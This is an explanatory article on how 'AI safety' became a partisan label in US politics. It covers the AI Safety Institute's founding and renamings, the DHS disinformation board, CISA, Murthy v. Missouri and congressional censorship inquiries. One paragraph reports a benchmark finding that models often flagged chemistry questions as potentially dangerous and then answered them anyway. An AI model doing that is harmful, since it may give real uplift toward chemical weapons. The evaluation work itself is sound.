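# How "AI safety" became a partisan label in US politics, and what that did to the government's AI institute

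## The US AI Safety Institute and the meanings of "AI safety"

The US AI Safety Institute is a small office in the Department of Commerce that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and writes guidance for the companies that build them. Joe Biden's administration founded it in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Donald Trump's administration has since renamed it twice, and neither new name includes the word "safety".

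Over those three years many Republicans came to associate "AI safety" with online censorship, "woke AI", the effective altruism movement and Biden himself. Critics use "woke AI" to mean systems that they believe developers build to give left-wing answers or to put diversity goals above accuracy. Some of these associations were better founded than others, and judging them takes some knowledge of what the institute did, what it had no power to do, and which of several quite different jobs people in Washington meant by "AI safety".

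### A measurement agency

Congress created NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Its staff keep the country's reference standards for quantities such as length, mass and time, and several of its scientists have won Nobel Prizes. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for federal agencies, describes NIST's work as "measurement science, standards, and technology". NIST does not license products or issue fines. Manufacturers adopt its standards because their suppliers, customers and competitors use the same ones.

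NIST's AI work before the institute followed this pattern. In January 2023 the agency published its AI Risk Management Framework, a set of methods for finding and reducing the risks of the AI systems an organisation builds or uses. In slides for an advisory committee, NIST (2024) called the framework "a voluntary resource".

An agency that works this way depends on looking neutral. Companies have to obey a regulator even if they suspect it of bias, but they can ignore NIST, and a standard is worth very little if rivals don't agree to use it. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave an example in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), a public interview with the institute's first director. One government might demand a 10 on a safety scale and another might accept a 5, but they can still share the scale if they agree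 on what a 10 is. NIST defines the scale and leaves others to set the passing mark.

Deciding what to measure is harder to keep out of politics than the measurement itself. In 2023, a Democratic White House made that decision for advanced AI.

### Founding and powers

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which assigned AI work to many federal agencies. According to a chart by the law firm Brownstein, NIST had 270 days to write a companion to its risk framework for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound), add a companion to its guidance on secure software, start an effort to build benchmarks for AI capabilities, and draw up guidelines for "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

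Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute two days later in a speech in London. MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute* quotes her as saying, "President Biden and I have established the United States AI Safety Institute". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was in Britain the same day for an international summit on AI safety. The U.S. Department of Commerce's press release, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), had a headline that began "At the Direction of President Biden". Congress had no part in creating the institute, which had no statute of its own. In June 2026 a House committee was only just advancing a bill to supply one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

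In February 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that Raimondo had named Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. Kelly came from the White House National Economic Council, where, she said in the CSIS interview, she had been "one of the driving forces behind the AI executive order". Anyone who wanted to tie the institute to Biden could therefore point to its origins from the start, but those origins did not show whether its technical work was politically biased.

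Allen asked Kelly why the government needed such an office, given that companies already lose customers when their products prove unsafe. Kelly replied that federal agencies hold knowledge that companies lack, for instance about cyberattacks in the defence and intelligence agencies and about biological threats in the health and homeland security departments. She added that each laboratory was developing its own tests and practices, so there was no common standard. She also rejected the idea that safety work slows the industry down, arguing that people adopt what they trust and that adoption pays for further innovation.

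The institute had three main instruments, all voluntary for the companies. One was testing. On 29 August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers. It would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements were memorandums of understanding and not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

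The institute also published written guidance. In late July 2024, as the 270-day deadline arrived, NIST released final versions of several documents that Biden had ordered. The institute released the first draft of its own guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, at the same time. (A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that can be used for harm as easily as for good.) The draft listed seven objectives and 21 recommended practices for preventing deliberate misuse, and the public had 45 days to comment. Allen explained that such a document can matter even if it isn't legally binding, because a bank's chief technology officer who is about to buy an AI system can ask the seller to show that it follows the recommended practices.

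The institute also had a research consortium. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a NIST notice in the government's official gazette, invited any organisation with relevant expertise to apply. NIST accepted applicants first come, first served, and asked each to sign a standard research agreement. The notice cited existing statutes as legal authority. By July 2024 the consortium had about 280 members, including AI laboratories, universities, civil society groups, and firms in health care and finance.

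Kelly told Allen that the institute was "not a regulatory organization". Biden's order did impose one requirement on developers of the largest models. Any company that trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, roughly ten times what the biggest models on the market had then needed, had to report the model and its red-team results to the government. Another Commerce office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, administered this requirement under the Defense Production Act. Even Allen, who follows the subject for a living, said he would naturally have expected Kelly's institute to be in charge of it.

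Trump's appointees kept cooperation with the institute voluntary. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of AI in May 2025, "We're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The office has also never had the means to police an industry. Its allocation is $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

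### Three jobs under one name

Near the top of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden warned that irresponsible use of AI could worsen "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation", displace workers, stifle competition and endanger national security. These harms call for different skills and remedies, but a reader could fairly conclude that the administration saw them as parts of one problem. In Washington, "AI safety" came to cover at least three jobs: controlling what AI systems output, preventing discrimination, and preventing catastrophe.

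**Content moderation** means removing, labelling or demoting what users post on online platforms. Companies call this work "trust and safety". A typical task is deciding whether to leave up a post that gives the wrong date for an election. The equivalent task for a chatbot is deciding whether the chatbot should write such a post when asked.

Neither task is among the nine that NIST set for the institute's consortium. The institute did work on a related problem, the authentication of AI-generated content, which means finding ways to mark or detect a picture, recording or text that a machine has made. NIST published a draft survey of the available techniques in April 2024, and Kelly promised guidance on best practice later that year. Authentication establishes where a video came from, but the platform still decides whether anyone may post it, so the institute was not moderating content. The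 two activities do overlap, since a platform with a good detector can use it to demote whatever the detector finds, and Kelly herself counted "the depiction of events that never occurred" among the misuses that the draft guidance addressed.

The vocabulary made matters worse. The U.S. Department of Commerce's founding announcement gave the institute the lead on "AI safety and trust", and the departments that take down posts at social media companies are usually called "trust and safety". The techniques also overlap. A developer uses much the same method to train a chatbot not to give a recipe for nerve gas, use a racial slur or make a false claim about voting, and may well assign all three tasks to one "safety" team.

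**Preventing bias and discrimination** means checking whether an AI system treats groups of people unfairly. For example, if a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, an auditor would compare applicants with similar finances to see whether the model rejects one race more often than another. Kelly said existing regulators already had authority over AI uses such as lending and hiring, which she distinguished from her institute's focus on frontier models (the most capable models at a given time).

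The line was less clear in the early documents. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a law firm's summary of the announcement, lists "mitigating algorithmic discrimination" among the new institute's specialities. In its consortium notice, NIST listed "AI Fairness" as one of more than a dozen kinds of expertise it wanted, alongside economics and psychometrics. None of the notice's nine tasks mentions fairness, but several concern "trustworthy" AI, and NIST's risk framework treats managing harmful bias as part of trustworthiness. Bias was thus within the institute's founding remit but at the edge of its early work.

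**Preventing catastrophic risk** means reducing the danger that AI helps cause mass harm, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI systems. The institute put most of its effort into this. Its 2024 draft guidance dealt with models that could help someone mount stronger cyberattacks or develop chemical and biological weapons.

In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry test it had developed with the institute, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The project is a good example of the institute's daily work. The test has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts wrote questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or a poisoner, because earlier tests had mostly used openly harmful requests, which models recognise more easily. The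 test aims to measure "uplift", the help that a model gives a novice beyond what that person already knows. The roughly 30 frontier models that Scale tested answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models often flagged a question as potentially dangerous and then answered it anyway. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but they found no such relationship.

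Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the first subject. He also said the partnership grew out of contacts dating from the institute's founding, so the project spans both administrations. NIST has kept that emphasis. Its current page for the institute, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks on which evaluations will focus. NIST is also taking public comments until February 2027 on draft guidance on measuring uplift.

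### Partisan coding, effective altruism and longtermism

Partisan coding happens when a subject comes to signal membership of one party, so that people judge it by who supports it. A rough test is to keep the policy fixed and change the sponsor. A senator who likes the idea of testing chatbots for chemical weapons knowledge, but stops liking it on hearing that Biden's staff set up the programme, is responding to partisan coding. A senator who objects that the tests cost too much, or that the government should not handle companies' unreleased models, disagrees with the policy itself. These reactions are hard to tell apart in practice, because people seldom announce that they are following their party and usually have a policy argument ready when they are.

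Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to do the most good they can. It took shape around philosophers at Oxford in about 2010 and at first emphasized finding the charities that save the most lives per dollar, such as those that hand out malaria nets. Many members still work on global health or animal welfare, but others give priority to preventing an AI catastrophe and have supplied money and people to AI safety research.

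Some people moved from charity to AI because of longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in decisions now. The reasoning is partly arithmetic. If a trillion people might live in the centuries ahead, lowering the chance of human extinction by one in a million is worth, on average, a million lives. Critics answer that nobody can estimate such tiny probabilities, and that people who may never exist do not have the same claim on us as people who are suffering today.

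People can want a test like DualChem without settling that dispute, because a chemical attack would kill people alive now and preventing one is an ordinary task of government. Many people who work on catastrophic risk are neither effective altruists nor longtermists, though the groups overlap.

### The institute's three names

The dates of the first two names are firm. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), by the AI policy advocacy group ARI, dates the announcement of the second name to 3 June 2025. The third name is consistent with an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government usage, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes. That name was in use within a month of the order.

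- 1 November 2023: US AI Safety Institute (AISI)
- 3 June 2025: Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)
- Autumn 2026, by 28 October: Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)

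## Federal disinformation work before the institute: the DHS board and CISA

When Kamala Harris announced the institute in November 2023, Republicans had spent eighteen months fighting two bodies in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) over online speech. These were the Disinformation Governance Board, which collapsed three weeks after its launch, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect systems such as power grids and voting equipment from attack. Critics accused both of using a protective mission as cover for policing speech. These disputes still had influence later, when Senate staff invoked the 2020 election and the pandemic in a memo about the institute.

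### The Disinformation Governance Board

The public learned of the board on 27 April 2022 from the last section of a Politico newsletter. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Politico reported that DHS was setting up a body to coordinate its work on false information, "focused specifically on irregular migration and Russia". The same day, a congressional subcommittee questioned the homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, about disinformation. The board's director, Nina Jankowicz, had studied Russian information operations and advised the government of Ukraine. DHS explained little else about the board for nearly a week.

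DHS then issued a fact sheet, which Media Bias/Fact Check's *DHS Disinformation Governance Board Fact Sheet* (2022) reproduces. It described the board as "an internal working group" that would make sure the department's existing work on disinformation respected free speech, privacy and civil rights. Disinformation here means false information that someone spreads to mislead people. DHS singled out Russia, China, Iran and human-smuggling groups, according to PolitiFact. A typical case would be a smuggler telling migrants that the border is open. By this account, the board would have supervised DHS officials and had no say over what Americans posted.

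In the name "Disinformation Governance Board", DHS apparently used "governance" to mean the rules its own staff would follow, but a reader could easily conclude that officials would decide which statements were false and act against them. Critics called the board "Orwellian" and likened it to the Ministry of Truth, the propaganda office in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Civil liberties advocates joined Republican commentators in attacking it, according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University. Two days before the board was announced, Twitter had agreed to sell itself to Elon Musk, who promised to relax its rules on speech, and some conservatives saw the board as the administration's response.

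Jankowicz's record added to the criticism of the board. The libertarian magazine Reason (2022) pointed to her recent criticism of "free speech absolutists". In October 2020 she had also dismissed the story of a laptop belonging to Biden's son Hunter as a Trump campaign product, and news organisations later authenticated many of the emails on it. It was fair to ask whether someone with those views should run an office that promised to protect free speech, but much of the abuse she received had little to do with that question. *New 'disinformation' board paused amid free-speech questions* (Merchant and Seitz, 2022) described "frenzied conspiracy theories" about the board and violent threats against its director.

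DHS paused the board on 18 May and Jankowicz resigned. In *How DHS's disinformation board fell victim to misinformation*, Bond (2022) described relentless attacks from right-wing media and Republican lawmakers, but also noted that the department's early silence had added to fears that the board would police speech. Mayorkas disbanded it in August on the recommendation of an advisory council of former officials and security experts. By then, its critics included some current and former officials, according to *Homeland Security Agency Cancels Disinformation Board*, a Crime and Justice News digest of Wall Street Journal reporting.

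The most damaging evidence came from internal DHS documents obtained by the Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Josh Hawley, who wrote to Mayorkas about them in June 2022. Mayorkas had testified that the board was a working group that would develop guidelines and guardrails. The senators replied that the documents showed "much more than a simple 'working group'". In the documents, DHS staff described the board as the department's forum for governing policies, plans and activities on false information. The documents also included notes for a planned meeting with Twitter executives.

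The senators were right that DHS had understated the board's influence, since a body that coordinates a whole department's policy has more influence than one that drafts guardrails. But the documents do not show that the board could order a company to take anything down, and DHS closed it before it had done any public work. That October, Reason cited new reporting that DHS was still pursuing the same project without the board, so a suspicious reader could conclude that the government had only dropped an unpopular name.

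### CISA and election rumours

Congress created CISA in 2018 with broad support from both parties, and Trump signed the law. DHS already classified voting systems as critical infrastructure, so the new agency helped states defend voter rolls and counting machines from hackers. Its staff reasoned that a false rumour about a voting machine could damage an election much as a hacker could. In autumn 2020 they started a web page that answered common rumours. After the vote, the agency's director, Chris Krebs, said the election had been secure. Trump, who was claiming widespread fraud, fired him.

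CISA also forwarded reports to social media companies, a practice its staff called "switchboarding". A county clerk who saw a post with the wrong election date could send it to CISA, directly or through a nonprofit called the Center for Internet Security. CISA would pass it to Twitter or Facebook, and the company would decide whether the post broke its rules. Many of these messages carried a notice that CISA did not have or seek the ability to remove posts. Officials have said they helped states notify the companies and never instructed or coerced anyone, according to MeriTalk.

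Reports of false claims about voting also reached the platforms through the Election Integrity Partnership, a group of researchers led by Stanford University and the University of Washington. The partnership looked for such claims itself and took reports from election officials and others. Stanford students who had interned at CISA came up with the idea for it, and the agency's staff stayed in touch with the researchers through the 2020 election. By the partnership's own count, platforms labelled, removed or restricted about 35% of the links it sent them. That rate is consistent with the defenders' claim that companies made their own decisions, but it also means that a project with close ties to a federal agency affected a good deal of speech.

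In a June 2023 staff report, *The Weaponization of CISA*, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee argued that the agency had moved from foreign propaganda to Americans' own speech, and had used outside groups to do what the Constitution forbids the government to do itself. There was evidence that CISA's mission had widened. In 2021 it turned its task force on foreign influence into a team for "mis-, dis- and malinformation", dropping the word "foreign" from the name. Malinformation is true or fact-based information used out of context to mislead or harm. Krebs's successor, Jen Easterly, said that year that the most critical infrastructure was "our cognitive infrastructure", meaning people's ability to agree on facts.

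Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, reached similar conclusions in a September 2025 report. The committee's staff found that CISA had pressured companies over protected speech, built programmes to flag content and then largely outsourced them, expanded this work without challenge, and given evasive answers to the department's inspector general. Cruz blamed the Biden administration. But the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, pointed out in *How a Government Agency You've Never Heard of Censored Everyday Americans* that the most overt efforts came around the 2020 election, when Trump was president. Democrats did not invent the work, though it continued under Biden.

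CISA had pulled back from disinformation work before the institute existed. It stopped switchboarding, the practice of forwarding reports of suspected election misinformation to social media companies, before the 2022 midterms. On Election Day 2023, six days after Harris announced the institute, it had no contact with any social media company, its officials told NPR (Michigan Public, 2024).

### Missouri v. Biden

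The main legal test began in May 2022, when Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued the Biden administration. They alleged that officials had violated the First Amendment by pressuring platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Lawyers call this kind of informal pressure "jawboning". Because private companies may remove posts on their own, the plaintiffs had to show that the government was responsible for the removals.

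On 4 July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana, Terry Doughty, barred several agencies from urging platforms to remove protected speech. He wrote that, if the allegations were true, the case arguably involved "the most massive attack against free speech" in the country's history. That September the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals sharply narrowed his order but agreed that some officials had coerced or "significantly encouraged" the platforms. In October it added CISA to the order, holding that the agency had probably violated the Constitution by pushing companies towards stricter rules on election-related speech. The Supreme Court suspended the order two weeks later and took the case, but the October decision was still the most recent appeals court ruling when Harris announced the institute.

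The Supreme Court reversed that ruling, six to three, on 26 June 2024 in *Murthy v. Missouri*. It decided only that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which in federal court requires a real injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. These plaintiffs wanted an order governing future conduct, so they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one of them because of something a government defendant did.

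Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, looked at past restrictions for evidence of that risk. According to the syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), each plaintiff needed to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform suppressed the plaintiff's posts on it, and most could not. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate, and had begun restricting the plaintiffs' COVID-19 posts before the communications at issue started. Jim Hoft, who runs a conservative news site, had the complaint closest to CISA's election work. He said Twitter had restricted him under its policy on hacked material, which he said the FBI had influenced, but his own declaration showed that Twitter had acted under a rule against posting intimate images without consent. The Court found no evidence that the restrictions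 on him were likely traceable to the FBI or CISA.

Jill Hines, a health activist, had the best case, but Facebook had started acting against her before almost all of its contacts with the White House and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The most intense contacts had also subsided by the time she sued, so she could not show that they were likely to harm her again.

*Murthy v. Missouri*, by the free speech group FIRE, explains that the Supreme Court did not decide whether officials had violated the First Amendment. The majority accepted that the government had "played a role in at least some" moderation decisions. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, would have held that at least one plaintiff had standing and that the White House had coerced Facebook, according to SCOTUSblog. The dissent's conclusion about coercion concerned the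 White House and vaccines, so it offers limited support for the claim that CISA coerced anyone over elections.

Commentators on both sides read more into the ruling than it contained. *Americans' Right to Speak Suffers a Body Blow From Supreme Court* (Fitzhenry and von Spakovsky, 2024) treated the government's "coordinated censorship" as an established fact. Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Rejects Conspiracy Theory Behind Murthy v Missouri* had the opposite slant. The majority did rebuke the Fifth Circuit for having "glossed over complexities in the evidence", and Barrett wrote that many of Doughty's factual findings appeared to be clearly wrong. But the majority found only that these plaintiffs had failed to connect their injuries to officials. It did not find that officials had always acted lawfully.

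The case ended in March 2026 without a trial. By then Trump's Justice Department was defending the suit, and it agreed with the plaintiffs. Attorney General Pam Bondi said in a Justice Department statement (2026) that the Biden administration had "coerced social media companies". The two sides signed a consent decree, a settlement that a judge can enforce. It bars the surgeon general, the CDC and CISA from threatening to punish platforms unless they suppress protected speech. Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026) reports that the decree covers only the plaintiffs and five platforms and runs for ten years, and that the Brownstone Institute, which wanted more, called its concessions "decorative".

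The decree also permits much of what CISA did. According to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* (2026), officials may still give companies information that "the companies are free to use as they wish", and may say publicly that a post is wrong. If CISA's account of switchboarding is accurate, the agency could still forward a clerk's report without breaching the decree.

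### The argument over pressure

The critics' best case holds even without proof of an explicit threat. Congress told CISA to protect infrastructure, and the agency ended up passing along complaints about what citizens wrote. The writers usually did not know that a government office had a role, so they could not contest its involvement. A federal agency's request also carries more weight than a neighbour's, because the government can investigate, sue and regulate the company that receives it. Cruz's staff wrote that the companies "never appeared to question" CISA's lack of authority. A category that includes true statements also gives officials wide discretion over which ones to flag.

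Defenders reply that someone has to tell a platform when a post gives voters the wrong election date, and that local officials are usually the first to know. The platforms wrote their own rules and often declined to act. Defenders also say the campaign against this work did harm. After Doughty's order, the FBI stopped meeting companies to share information about foreign influence operations. According to a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, the government resumed contact only cautiously in the spring of 2024, an election year, and congressional investigators had intimidated junior federal staff and university students.

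The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The defenders are persuasive about ordinary cases, such as a false polling date, and about how little evidence there is that CISA coerced anyone. But the critics also make a strong case that the work lacked limits, since nobody had written down where protecting an election ended and supervising the debate about it began.

### The cuts of 2025

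Trump signed an order against "federal censorship" on the day he returned to office. The following month CISA put on leave 17 employees who had worked on election security, and in March it cut about $10 million a year in funding for the Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that had relayed reports from election officials. The White House then asked Congress to cut $491 million from the agency's budget of roughly $3 billion, saying that CISA had been more focused on censorship than on protecting critical systems. By the end of the year CISA's workforce had fallen from about 3,400 to about 2,400. Only a small team had worked on disinformation, so the great majority of the people who left had worked on other things.

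The State Department's Global Engagement Center countered foreign propaganda abroad. It had about 120 staff and a budget of $61 million when Congress let its legal authority lapse in December 2024. Republicans objected that it had given money to the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that rated several conservative American news sites as risky places to advertise. The department moved part of the work to a smaller office. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed that office in April 2025, saying it had cost taxpayers more than $50 million a year and helped silence Americans.

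### How the institute compared

The institute shared several features with these bodies. The table compares it, as it stood under Biden, with the two in DHS.

| | Disinformation Governance Board | CISA | The institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "Governance" of disinformation, unexplained for a week | "Security", later stretched to cover rumours | "Safety", a word with several meanings |
| Statute | None | Yes, from 2018 | None |
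| Head | Jankowicz, with published views on online speech | Krebs, then Easterly | Elizabeth Kelly, from Biden's White House |
| Contact with companies | Planned | Forwarded particular posts | Tested models under voluntary agreements |
| Power over users' speech | None | No formal power, but platforms acted on some reports | No role in users' posts; possible indirect effect on chatbot answers |

The institute most resembled the board in how it began. The executive branch created each office on its own authority and gave it a name that outsiders could read their own fears into. An important difference is that Jankowicz had taken public positions on the subject her board would handle, whereas Kelly's best-known tie was to Biden's AI order. That tie made her look partisan to some, but it didn't reveal her views on what people should be allowed to post.

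The lack of a statute is a weaker point than it may seem. A law would have given Congress a chance to set limits, but CISA's mission widened even though it had a law, passed with votes from both parties. For critics who worry that a technical agency will drift into judging speech, what the statute says matters more than whether there is one.

CISA's history also explains why Kelly did little to reassure Republicans when she said her office was not a regulator. CISA could also say that it didn't regulate the platforms it dealt with, and Republicans had already decided that voluntary cooperation with the government could hide pressure. Someone who believed CISA had pressured platforms would want to know what the institute's staff asked of AI companies in private meetings.

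The comparison with CISA fails because the institute examined AI models, not citizens' posts. CISA forwarded posts by identifiable people, who could lose an audience as a result. The institute tested whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network. To establish a censorship claim like the one the Supreme Court examined in *Murthy*, a plaintiff would have to show that the institute pressed a particular company, that the company changed its model because of that pressure, and that the change suppressed the plaintiff's own speech. Neither the institute's testing agreements nor its draft guidance on misuse called for companies to suppress political opinions.

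A narrower worry remains. A company might adopt government advice on how its model should behave to stay on good terms with Washington, and that advice can affect what millions of people can read or write with the model. In their 2025 report, Cruz's staff urged Congress to remember CISA when it considered new "AI-focused government agencies".

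## How AI safety came to be called censorship

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the complaint about content moderation to AI before the institute existed. In June 2023 he published an essay against AI "doomers". According to Fortune (2023), he rejected the claim that AI might harm society through hate speech and misinformation. He accused a small group of "partisan social engineers" of trying to force their opinions on a technology he expected to become "the control layer for everything in the world". He told readers not to let "the thought police" suppress AI.

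That October, two weeks before Biden signed his AI order, Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He wrote that opponents of technology had run a "mass demoralization campaign" for sixty years under a dozen names. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reproduces the list, which includes "existential risk" (the danger of human extinction or permanent collapse), "trust and safety", and "risk management", a phrase that NIST had put in the title of its AI framework that January. 404 Media reported that Andreessen called these things enemies but specified that he meant "bad ideas", not bad people.

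The manifesto is weaker evidence of a censorship charge than the June essay. Andreessen objected to the items on its list mostly because he thought they slowed growth, and the list also includes "sustainability" and "de-growth". But anyone who already saw trust and safety teams as censors could now see people worried about human extinction listed alongside them.

After the 2024 election, Marc Andreessen made the censorship charge outright. UnHerd reported that in a Free Press interview, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, he called political control of AI "a thousand times more dangerous" than political control of social media, and possibly a million times. MRC Free Speech America (2024), a conservative media group, repeated his claims that companies had brought in social media censors to work on AI and that "trust and safety" was a disguise for crushing speech.

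These remarks were mainly about the companies. Andreessen said AI firms "were born as censorship machines" and that the censorship was "100% intentional". If he was right, the firms' own staff chose to censor, which makes it harder to blame a government testing office. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* also had trouble blaming the government, because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate.

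### Congress turns to AI

Republicans in Congress first complained about AI as a tool for censorship. In February 2024 a House Judiciary subcommittee accused the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, of paying for AI tools that could censor online speech "at scale". Ted Cruz's staff on the Senate Commerce Committee had already counted more than a hundred NSF grants for misinformation research between 2021 and 2023, worth over $66 million. One grant gave the University of Wisconsin $5 million for a dashboard to help officials spot "trending misinformation" and correct it.

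That July, within a week of NIST finishing its guidance on the risks of generative AI, Cruz used it to argue against a bill that would establish the institute in law. According to MeriTalk, he called the risks in it "extraordinary", citing misinformation, environmental impacts and the amplification of historical biases. In his prepared remarks, *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI* (Senate Commerce Committee), he mocked the idea of a bureaucracy that would stop AI from spreading disinformation, promoting bias, worsening climate change and annihilating humanity. He treated concerns about moderation, discrimination and catastrophe as a single agenda and invited his colleagues to reject all of it.

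Cruz continued to link AI safety with censorship that autumn. In September he wrote to RAND, a research organisation that had helped with Biden's AI order, and asked, among other things, about every federal grant it had received relating to "misinformation, malinformation, disinformation, or AI", according to Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). In a later letter to the Justice Department (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*), he described the institute's guidance on misuse as an expected "regulatory framework" for companies. He also warned that importing European AI policies would "pave the path for government regulation of speech", citing the European Union's action against Elon Musk's X over alleged misinformation. That case involved a social network and binding law, whereas the institute was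 offering advice to AI developers.

The House subcommittee published its own report on AI models, "Censorship's Next Frontier", in December 2024. In the subtitle, it accused the federal government of trying to control AI "to Suppress Free Speech". In *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, Harriet Hageman, one of the subcommittee's Republicans, presented the report as a follow-up to the February one on the NSF. But the complaints in the two reports need different evidence. A dashboard that finds rumours on Facebook may help someone remove posts, but it has no effect on what a chatbot will write. The NSF is also a separate agency from NIST, so its grants can show that the Biden administration was interested in misinformation, but not that NIST's AI institute was.

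A day earlier, a bipartisan House task force led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, had released its own AI report. It ran to 253 pages and made 89 recommendations, according to *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024). The ACLU, a civil liberties group, welcomed the report for recognising that AI systems can discriminate and for urging Congress to pass narrow laws against concrete harms. A Republican could consistently accept both this report and the subcommittee's, since someone can believe that AI can be biased without supporting federal pressure on developers. But the two reports gave the public very different pictures of what AI policy was about.

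In 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, he asked for all their documents and communications with the Biden administration about content moderation and suppression, to learn how far officials had "coerced or colluded" with them. OpenAI and Anthropic had testing agreements with the institute, so the request could cover any of their dealings with it that concerned content. Asking for private messages was a sensible way to investigate informal pressure, which seldom leaves a public record. But the request is evidence only of what Jordan suspected, not of what officials had told the companies.

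### The Future of Privacy Forum

The same year, Cruz opened an inquiry into the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that describes itself as a mediator on technology policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, called it a "woke AI nonprofit" and said Biden's AI agenda included "policing speech". The Forum had received grants from the NSF and the Department of Energy in February 2024, partly to help agencies "support the equitable use of AI". It had also joined the institute's research consortium.

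Cruz wrote that NIST had "tasked" the consortium's members with promoting AI fairness and trustworthy AI. He thought the real aim was to let the Biden administration create rules it could use against speech that "left-wing arbiters" disliked.

The senator had good reason to question the candour of the Forum, which takes public money. In 2024 it had announced the grants under a headline about advancing the White House's executive order. After Trump revoked the order, the Forum changed the headline to one about "Privacy Enhancing Technologies & AI" and removed the references to equity.

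But an edited press release is poor evidence of a plan to police speech. Most of the Forum's work that Cruz listed dealt with matters such as detecting AI phone calls and assessing privacy risks. Its comments on AI in political advertisements and on labelling synthetic content relate more closely to speech, but he gave no example of the Forum asking a company to suppress an opinion. Membership of the consortium is also weak evidence, since any qualified organisation could join and fairness was not among the consortium's nine tasks.

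### Who decides what is safe

A stronger version of the argument behind these inquiries is that a developer has to decide how its chatbot will respond to millions of questions, including some about politics, religion or disputed science, and a government office that defines "harmful" output influences those decisions. Words such as "hateful" and "misinformation" have no fixed definition, so whoever applies them can end up deciding which opinions are acceptable.

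For a time, many people treated the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory as misinformation, and platforms removed posts about it. *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, a 2025 report on CISA by Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee staff, points out that the FBI, the Energy Department and the CIA have since come to favour the theory. Had chatbots been in wide use in 2020, developers following official advice on misinformation might have trained them to call it false. If a chatbot leaves an idea out of an answer, there may be nobody who knows to object, whereas the author of a deleted post usually finds out and can complain.

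A standard does not have to be compulsory to have this effect. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advised in *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) that companies adopting the practices in NIST's profile might be able to cite them in defending against claims of negligence or bias, including claims by regulators. A company's lawyers will notice that ignoring the practices means giving up that defence. The government is also a large customer, and if customers start asking for compliance, a voluntary document can become nearly mandatory without a vote in Congress.

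This argument can hold even if no one at NIST had bad intentions, but it depends on what NIST and the institute asked developers to prevent. A standard that covers false or offensive statements gives officials much more room to favour some opinions than one that covers nerve gas.

### NIST's twelve risks

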